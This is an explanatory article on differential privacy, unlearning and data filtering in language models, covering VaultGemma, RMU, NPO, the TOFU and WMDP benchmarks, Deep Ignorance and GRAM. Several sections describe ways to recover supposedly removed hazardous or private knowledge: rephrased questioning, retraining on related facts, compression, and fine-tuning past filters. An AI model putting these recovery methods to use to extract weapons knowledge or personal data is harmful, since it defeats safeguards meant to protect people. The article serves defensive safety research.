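With $L=1$, a gradient of $(3,4)$ has length 5 and shrinks to $(0.6,0.8)$. A gradient of $(0.3,0.4)$ has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is $(0.9,1.2)$. If the noise is $(0.4,-0.5)$, the sum becomes $(1.3,0.7)$ and the average is $(0.65,0.35)$. The second step limits each record's contribution to length 1, however unusual the record is, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular record contributed. With only two records, the noise also distorts the direction of the average. With half a million records, the noise largely averages out, so private training needs very large batches.

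Each step uses up some privacy, and so does each release. Suppose a company retrains its model every month on the same customer records, with $\varepsilon=1$ each time. Under simple composition these values add up, so after a year the guarantee against someone who keeps all twelve versions is only $\varepsilon=12$. That allows a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, which is hardly a limit. If each release gets its guarantee from a single addition of Gaussian noise, with $\delta=0.00001$, tighter accounting gives about $\varepsilon=4$ for all twelve at the same $\delta$, a factor of about 55. A developer who expects many updates therefore has to plan the total in advance, and add more noise to each release or make fewer of them.

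The same reasoning applies to deletion. If the models before and after a deletion each have a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ for the deleted record, the privacy loss from comparing them is at most $\varepsilon=2$.

### What private training costs

In early experiments, the noise that protected the data also made the models much less useful. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small model with differential privacy ($\varepsilon=5$), the score of a planted phrase fell from 3.94 to 0.00045. But next-word accuracy also fell, from about 23% to 12%, and the model mostly produced only very common words. Wu's team found that noise strong enough to remove most of an attacker's advantage from having both versions of the model left it barely better than before fine-tuning.

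Google's VaultGemma is a much larger attempt. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it has 1 billion weights and was then the largest open-weight language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch. The guarantee is $\varepsilon\leq 2$ and $\delta\leq 1.1\times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

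Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without the guarantee, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how many factual statements were correct in texts from the same three models. The table's last row gives its results for science topics.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
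|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct statements about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google estimates the loss at about five years of progress. Privacy may not account for all of it, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method. But privacy plausibly explains the large gap in trivia. An obscure fact may appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one document, whether it contains a trivia answer or a home address.

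Google found no memorization in VaultGemma. It tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. The other Gemma models all reproduced some passages. The test is less informative about phone numbers and other short details, which can be easier to extract than long passages.

Researchers still use VaultGemma as their example. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes it to examine whether private pretraining affects how a model handles sensitive data in later fine-tuning. With 1 billion weights, VaultGemma is still very far from the models that companies sell, and no one has yet shown that differential privacy can produce a competitive one.

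### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee may protect a smaller unit than people assume. In VaultGemma, that unit is a sequence, not a person. If a woman's address appears in ten different sequences, $\varepsilon$ for all ten together is ten times larger, at $\varepsilon=20$, which corresponds to a factor of about 485 million. The model may then learn the address like any other common fact. Repeated documents cause the same problem, since Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times and each copy counts separately. These are worst-case limits, so the actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

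A developer can choose a larger unit, such as everything one customer has written, and limit that customer's total contribution to each training step. A customer who sends 500 emails then gets the same protection as one who sends a single email. This doesn't protect a person whom many other customers write about.

Later training needs its own privacy guarantee. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records in the ordinary way, Google's guarantee still covers the pretraining data but not those records. Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model protects the hospital's records but not the addresses the model memorized in pretraining. Neither guarantee covers what a user types into a conversation.

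Differential privacy also can't hide what an update is about without making the update pointless. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model on its emails so that it learns the firm's products and vocabulary. These appear in many emails, and comparing the updated model with the original may reveal them. To hide the whole set of emails, the privacy guarantee would have to treat them as a single unit. Zanella-Béguelin's team point out that the updated model could then be hardly more useful than the old one.

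## Does unlearning remove information or only hide it?

Differential privacy can't help with data that a model has already learned without it, so a developer needs unlearning to deal with that data. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the data whose effect should stay are called the retain set. A developer may want to remove particular records, perhaps because a person has invoked the right to erasure, or a whole subject, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

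Several unlearning methods now do well on the standard tests, but researchers disagree about whether they remove the information from the weights or only stop the model from giving it in its answers. If the information is only hidden, it may come back with the next update.

### The retrained model as a yardstick

The usual yardstick is a model that the developer retrains from scratch without the forget set. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let $A$ be the training program, $D$ the full dataset, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $O$ of possible models,

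$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_f)\in O]=\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f)\in O]$$

Nobody who examined the finished model could then tell whether the developer had unlearned the data or never used them.

Retraining meets this definition automatically, but it takes a lot of computation. The developer deletes the forget set, starts again from random weights and repeats every later stage, including instruction training, preference training and customers' own fine-tuning. The computation grows with the number of tokens processed. The largest models in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents processed about 260 billion tokens in training, while an approximate method that makes ten passes over a forget set of 100,000 tokens processes only a million. A developer could save up deletion requests and retrain once for all of them, but people would have to wait, and even one retraining of a commercial model would process far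 more than 260 billion tokens.

Comparison with a retrained model also shows how much forgetting to aim for, which is usually less than people expect. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) scored how much a Llama-3.1-8B model's answers about fictional authors overlapped with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. On the forget set, the original model scored between 93 and 99, while a model retrained without those authors still scored between 39 and 41. If the correct answer is "Her father was a plumber and her mother was a judge", a model that guesses both jobs wrongly will still share most of its words. A method that pushed the overlap to zero would make the model answer differently from the retrained one, and its odd answers could reveal which data was removed.

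Retraining a model without a record does not always remove the information in that record. If a developer drops one web page about the World Health Organization, the new model will learn the year the organization was founded from other pages. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore distinguishes "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning in a narrower sense, which removes a concept or an ability. Untraining may be enough for a patient's file, but it is enough for weapons knowledge only if the developer has found everything in the training data that bears on the subject.

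### What the approximate methods change

Gradient ascent, the reversed training that did badly in RESTOR, soon damages the rest of the model when used alone. Researchers therefore usually add ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ balances the two aims, but the first term still has no lower limit.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a built-in brake. Applied to whole answers, its loss is the average of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$ over the forget set, where $r$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. Differentiating this shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a strength of

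$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r=1$, so $w=1$ and the two methods apply equally strong updates. Suppose the answer has 20 tokens and each has become half as likely. Then $r=2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. With $\beta=0.1$, $r^\beta$ is $2^{-2}=0.25$ and $w$ is 0.4. Once each token is a quarter as likely, $w$ drops to about 0.12, while gradient ascent keeps a weight of 1. A larger $\beta$ makes $w$ fall sooner, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. Later tests include two variants, SimNPO, which simplifies the formula, and AltPO, which also rewards the model for a plausible alternative answer.

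These formulas require only that certain answers become unlikely after certain questions. They don't refer to what the weights contain, so a small change near the model's output could satisfy them while leaving the computation in earlier layers unchanged.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal states instead. Let $h_\theta$ be the state at a chosen layer, $x_f$ a text on the forget topic and $x_r$ a text to retain. In simplified form, RMU minimises

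$$L=\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets its length and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's state. The first term drives the state towards a long, meaningless vector whenever the text concerns the forget topic. The second keeps the state unchanged on other text. Later layers then receive nonsense about the forbidden topic and produce nonsense. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, likewise concludes that RMU mostly floods the model's internal signal with "junk" in hazardous contexts.

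### Fictional authors and dangerous questions

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the model learns about the authors through fine-tuning, retraining one without the forgotten authors for comparison takes only one more fine-tuning run. The main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models differ in how they treat right and wrong answers. A score near 1 means the test found no difference. The forget set for two authors has only 40 questions, so the test can easily miss a real difference.

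WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Its biology part has about 1,200 questions on what someone would need to know before attempting something dangerous, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, and its cybersecurity part has 1,987. A model that knows nothing should get about a quarter right by guessing. The summary of the work that introduced WMDP, as listed by the research training program MATS, reports that RMU lowers the score while maintaining general abilities in fields such as biology and computer science.

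WMDP lacks TOFU's advantage of a reference model trained without the data to be forgotten. Models learn the hazardous knowledge during pretraining, so producing such a reference would require a whole new pretraining run. Researchers instead compare scores with chance, which is 25%, but a model that had never read anything dangerous could still score higher by using general biology to rule out some wrong options. A score of 25% also can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but can't use it.

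### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and the developer had trained and then unlearned in the same way. If the information is really gone, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information must be zero:

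$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

The weights would then not help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so they devised a practical test. They unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing one stranger's year of birth doesn't help a model guess another's, so if retraining brings back answers about the facts it left out, those answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

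The experiments used four kinds of material: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and random birth years for invented people, which the model had learned beforehand. Most used Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain text and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact in every format.

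Deeb and Roger then divided the retrained unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Among versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material, this ratio was always above 88%. Even when they applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

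The ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned one 62%, a ratio of about 89%. If each question has four options, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 36%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores leaves the unlearned model with 37 of the original's 45 points, so it has still kept 82% of the knowledge.

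Ordinary updates can have a similar effect, which is called relearning when further training causes it. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which training on harmless data brought back knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten. They also cite a study in which compressing a model to fewer bits did the same, presumably because unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding undid the change. A customer could do either without meaning to. But further training doesn't always cause relearning. In the experiments with Enron addresses, fine-tuning on generated pairs hardly changed how many addresses GPT-2 Medium revealed after NPO.

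### Putting the question another way

Retraining requires control over the model, but most users can only ask questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, tested how well unlearning holds up against varied questioning. Microsoft Research summarized the work on November 30, 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied four unlearning methods to two of those authors. A second model rephrased the 40 questions about them in eight styles, including role-play, multiple choice and passages to complete, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

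| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, average of all styles | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The average was 87.5% without unlearning, so the three methods with high forget quality reduced leaks by only 12 to 15 percentage points. RMU did worst, but its forget quality was not especially high either.

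These figures are less reliable than they look because the judge makes mistakes. It counted a response as a leak if the response scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fluent wrong answer can score that high. One model wrote "an architect and a journalist" where the correct answer was a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave that response 0.739. A person checked ten responses and found the judge right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

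Some of the facts are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could infer from his surname. Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a model retrained without data on the two authors, so we can't tell how far 72.8% is above the rate from guessing.

Some information clearly survived. After AltPO, the model correctly answered that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt. After NPO, it reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. The model is unlikely to have guessed either answer. The high rate for direct questions is also evidence of this, since a method that matched the retrained model should not need protection from them.

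The same questions in seven other languages led to far fewer leaks (33 in 1,116 responses, or about 3%). German had the highest rate at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. The comparison with English is rough because the team measured these leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge, and did not try to get around refusals. Word overlap may also work poorly for answers in another script.

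Methods that leave the weights unchanged did worst on forget quality. One puts examples of wrong answers in the prompt, and another adds a few trained vectors to it. They scored 0.41 and 0.27 with two authors to forget, and both scored below 0.01 with twenty. These methods can't remove information from the weights, and with twenty authors they didn't imitate forgetting well either.

### Looking inside

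Internal measurements can show whether a model that fails a test still favours the right answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic on November 23, 2026, uses such measurements to study publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

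The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* that some of the 23 models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

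A model without the knowledge would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if the wording hinted at it. A rate of more than half is well above that. The remaining nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, but the ranking can't prove it, because a method that only scrambles internal states would also disrupt the probabilities.

Unlearning hid answers in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the calculation that follows. This group includes the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, and the behavior is consistent with the formula for RMU. In the other models, the answer seems to form halfway through the layers and gets suppressed shortly before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR work this way, according to 新智元. They strengthen neurons that are active on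 all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of hundreds in TAR's case.

This helps explain Deeb and Roger's results. If unlearning mostly adds a general disturbance or a block at the end, it affects thousands of facts through the same few changes. Retraining on some of the facts weakens those changes and makes the others accessible too.

### Tests that teach

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, a paper co-written by the UK AI Security Institute, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. They argue that some tests add substantial new information to the model and may teach it the information that the tests appear to recover. They also found that results vary greatly from task to task and that many tests rely on spurious correlations.

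The objection that a test may teach the model the information is strongest against tests that retrain a model on the forget set and measure how quickly it recovers. Suppose an unlearned model recovers in 50 steps. If a model that never saw the data would need 500, the unlearned model had kept some of the information. If it would also need 50, the retraining has simply taught the data to both models. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with a model that never saw the data, which is rarely available for knowledge from pretraining.

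Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem by never training on the facts they tested. The random birth years are the least open to the objection because they share no pattern that a model could learn, and a separate check confirmed that they were independent. The exam questions and WMDP are more open to it, since two questions may draw on the same piece of biology even after the obvious overlaps are removed. The exact percentages for those sets are therefore less certain, but the objection hardly affects the result for birth years.

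Varied questioning involves no training, but a question can still supply information, as a multiple-choice question does by including the right answer. The results also support the complaint about tasks, because after AltPO the leak rate ranged from 45% to 90% depending on the style of question. A developer could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model by choosing a different test. Feng and colleagues recommend that a test add as little information as possible and suit the way people will use the model.

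Hidden and removed are also not the only possible outcomes. TRIAGE, the evaluation framework by Ataee and Triantafillou, measures what unlearning changed and where. For each weight, it takes the squared gradient of the error on a text, averaged over many texts. Elastic weight consolidation uses a similar measure of sensitivity. Let $S(C;\theta)$ be the list of these values for a collection of texts $C$. The change is

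$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert S(C;\theta)-S(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert S(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after unlearning. TRIAGE computes it for the forget topic, for harmless knowledge from the same field and for general text, and sorts the result into one of four classes:

- **No-op:** sensitivity hardly changed on any of the texts.
- **Partially localized:** it changed more on the forget topic than on related harmless knowledge.
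- **Collateral dominant:** it changed at least as much on the related knowledge.
- **Globally destructive:** general text changed about as much as the targeted field.

The table shows three methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP topics.

| Method | Forget topic | Related harmless knowledge | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partially localized |
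| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | Collateral dominant |

The labels overstate the measured difference between RMU and its variant. RMU's change is only about one point larger on the forget topic than on related knowledge, and the margin of error for related knowledge is 1.2 points. A method's class can also vary by model and benchmark.

TRIAGE can show that a method has barely changed a model. That would be strong evidence against removal for a broad subject like weapons knowledge, but weaker evidence for TOFU, where undoing a brief fine-tuning may need only small changes. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large change does not prove removal. For example, RMU clearly alters how the model handles hazardous text, yet retraining brought the knowledge back in Deeb and Roger's test.

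### Resisting relearning

Some newer methods try to make unlearning survive later training. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) describes several approaches. Some disrupt the model's internal states, as RMU does, and others try to locate and disable the neurons or directions that carry the unwanted ability. A third approach, meta-learning, simulates attempts to teach the knowledge back and adjusts the weights so that these attempts make little progress. Wang et al. (2025) train for invariance, looking for unlearned weights that later training on other tasks would hardly disturb.

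Invariance is attractive for security alignment because most updates come from customers who have no interest in recovering the removed material. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on appointment letters, for example, the unlearning only has to survive ordinary training, which is a more modest goal than stopping a determined attacker.

Resistance to retraining doesn't show that the information is gone. TAR, a meta-learning method of the kind just described, was also one of the methods that suppressed answers near the output in Anthropic's study. Deeb and Roger point out that counting retraining steps can mislead for such methods, because these methods are designed to make fine-tuning slower or harder. A model may relearn slowly because it has lost the knowledge or because its weights have become hard to train. In the second case, the protection only delays someone who has a downloaded copy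 and plenty of time.

### Holes in wanted knowledge

Stronger unlearning might leave less information hidden in the model, but it tends to damage knowledge that should stay. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated questions on subjects both close to the unlearned content and further from it. For up to 98.7% of their test cases, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies even though the original model could answer. The procedure searches for weak spots, so this figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Standard benchmarks failed to reveal this damage, as the same models had lost little on them.

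TRIAGE suggests that unlearning's side effects are likely to appear in harmless material close to the unlearned subject. After RMU, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B was unchanged on general text but had risen roughly a hundredfold on harmless text from the same fields as the hazardous material. A biology student might therefore find the model useless for coursework unrelated to weapons, while its score on a broad exam with a few biology questions would hardly change. To detect such losses, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds harmless problems much closer to the unlearned subject than those in general exams.

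A method can match the retrained model on the forget set and still damage knowledge it should have kept. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, one version of the LLM Beliefs method had an overlap of 39.28 on ten forgotten authors, compared with 39.27 for the retrained model. On the authors it should have kept, its overlap was 64, compared with 91 for the retrained model.

Removing a fact is hard partly because facts share weights. The Anthropic researchers found one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that activates on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth gospel, making the word "John" more likely in both cases. Removing this neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking would also affect its knowledge of the Bible.

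A single fact also involves many neurons. 新智元 reports that deleting 15 of 18 test facts required intervening on 44 to 273 neurons per fact. After the researchers removed the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of saying it didn't know. Removing a fact may therefore leave the model giving a confident false answer, which for a medical fact could be worse than leaking the true one.

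### What suppression is still good for

Suppression can be useful when the provider runs the model itself. If each attempt has a 1% chance of extracting a passage, someone who tries 500 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. If suppression lowers the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the chance of any success in 500 attempts falls to about 5%.

Unlearning that disrupts a model's computation on a dangerous subject can also back up refusals. If a customer's fine-tuning makes the model answer questions on that subject, its answers may still be useless. The same fine-tuning might weaken both protections, so the provider can't rely on this backup but can check the updated model before releasing it.

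These benefits shrink once people can download the weights. They can then retrain or compress the model as they like, and the provider can no longer limit their attempts to recover the hidden information. A company that has only suppressed a person's data should not tell that person that it has deleted the data.

Suppression is easier to justify as a temporary measure. Developers periodically train new models from scratch and can leave the forget set out of the next one. Until that model is ready, suppression reduces leaks from the old one.

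## Can models be built so that unwanted knowledge is absent or deletable?

Developers have options before training a model that they no longer have once it is trained. They can leave unwanted material out of the training data, or confine it to a part of the model that they can remove later. They can save checkpoints that help undo the effect of particular data. They can also keep private records in a database instead of training on them.

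| Design | What the developer can remove | Main cost | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A subject chosen before training | Sorting the data and losing some harmless text | Restoring the subject takes a lot of text about it |
| Removable modules | Any of several subjects chosen before training | A more complicated training process | Similar to filtering, but in smaller tests |
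| Saved checkpoints | Particular data chosen after training | Keeping old checkpoints and training records | Uncertain, as with other unlearning |
| External memory | Single records at any time | Tracking every copy and related note | The weights never held the record, but other stored text may reveal it |

### Leaving the material out

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their filter first searches for technical terms from a list and keeps every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training text. A small language model then classifies the remaining documents by meaning, so advice to cover your cough can stay even if it mentions pathogens.

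The whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they dropped everything the word list caught from the main training text. They used the second stage only in a milder version of the filter, for the last 50 billion tokens.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They scored no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank version of WMDP's biology questions, and somewhat better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores further. This method, applied after training, scrambles a model's internal states on a chosen subject, much as RMU does.

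Filtering proved much stronger when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The test with harmless data is at least as important for security alignment. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Therefore, a customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on ordinary documents is unlikely to bring the knowledge back by accident.

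A determined person might still train the unwanted knowledge into the models. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the models originally processed, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the datasets and questions for WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about the removed subject well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering this way, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together.

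### Why filtering did less for Kimi

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than its predecessor, after removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

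The timing of the removal may be part of the reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the weights still reflect any cyberattack material in K3's pretraining data, and the removal affected only the later training. EleutherAI's models were never trained on the text that was filtered out.

Whether filtering works probably also depends on the kind of ability. EleutherAI suspects that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. It requires some specialized facts, but also skill at reading code and finding mistakes, which a model can learn from harmless programming. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds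 of task. A model that gets better at finding bugs in order to fix them will usually also get better at exploiting them.

The two tests also measure different things, since WMDP consists of factual questions, while Moonshot was trying to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits. The results therefore don't show that filtering fails in large models. Settling that would require pretraining a large model from scratch on filtered data and testing it on the same tasks.

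The remaining ability matters more because the model is open-weight. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and Maier gives November 4 as the promised deadline. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can train it further, including on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

### Teaching a subject to only part of the model

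Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* found 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed knowledge, so a company that wanted a second version for vetted virologists would have to train it separately.

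In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer reserves some of a model's weights for an unwanted subject and limits what the other weights learn from texts about it. If this works, deleting the reserved weights after training removes the model's knowledge of the subject and little else.

Shilov and colleagues, working largely at Anthropic, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer and treat texts in three ways:

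- When a text has the label of the unwanted subject, the whole model predicts the next token, but the program sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
- When a text clearly concerns something else, the program switches the reserved weights off, and the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- When the label is uncertain, the whole model predicts and learns as usual.

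In a simplified example, a model has one reserved weight at 0.50 and one general weight at 2.00. A text on the unwanted subject gives them gradients of 0.4 and −0.3. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would move the weights to 0.46 and 2.03. Selective gradient masking also moves the reserved weight to 0.46 but leaves the general weight at 2.00. After training, the developer sets the reserved weight to zero.

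Little knowledge from unlabeled text remained after deletion in one experiment, even though an unlabeled text about viruses, for example, can change every weight. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They had deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

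They argue that training on the labelled texts makes the reserved weights specialise. When the model is then trained on an unlabelled Spanish story, these weights already contribute most to predicting it, so they also do most of the learning. Gradient measurements supported this. The share that leaked into the general weights also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

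A second experiment used Wikipedia text and models with 254 million weights, with biology as the subject. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the text.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
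| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking was as robust as the stricter filter and did not require discarding all the text on medicine and chemistry, but the model learned general subjects about 6% more slowly.

### One training run, sixteen models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), works like this:

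1. Add a small module of extra neurons to each layer for every restricted subject, beside the layer's usual neurons.
2. On general text, train the shared weights. In a set share of batches, also switch on one module at random, so that the shared weights get used to having it there.
3. On text about a restricted subject, switch on that subject's module and train it. The other modules stay off.
4. After training, keep or delete each module.

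For an input $h$, the modified part of a layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ stands for the usual neurons and $E_i$ for the module on subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main experiment had four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Four switches have $2^4 = 16$ settings, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A company could give a biosecurity laboratory the version with only virology switched on.

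Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from restricted text. In the four-subject experiment, the general weights also learned from about half of the restricted batches. These updates make the model better at a subject when its module is on, but leave more knowledge of the subject in the model when the module is off.

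Roland and colleagues scored a model's knowledge of a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text about the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small test with children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Scores for removed topics stay well above zero because predicting any story mostly requires knowing English.

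GRAM again matched filtering on the four realistic subjects in a model with 800 million weights. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five: one for general text alone and one for each subject. The team then compared the methods at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping only virology. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind in larger models. But the team ran each experiment only once at 2 billion weights and above.

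GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half of the training data had no labels. It then scored 0.60 on removed subjects (lower is better), while filtering scored 0.85 because the filter let all the unlabelled text through. With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. In that method, the developer trains a model on general text only and then adds a detachable LoRA adapter for each subject. But these adapters interfered with each other when several were active, while GRAM's modules did not.

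There is less evidence that GRAM withstands later training than there is for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed subjects with about half a million tokens each, and GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, but EleutherAI's test for *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether instruction and preference training would preserve the separation or weaken it. A customer's ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the routing rules, so new text on virology could add that knowledge directly to the shared weights.

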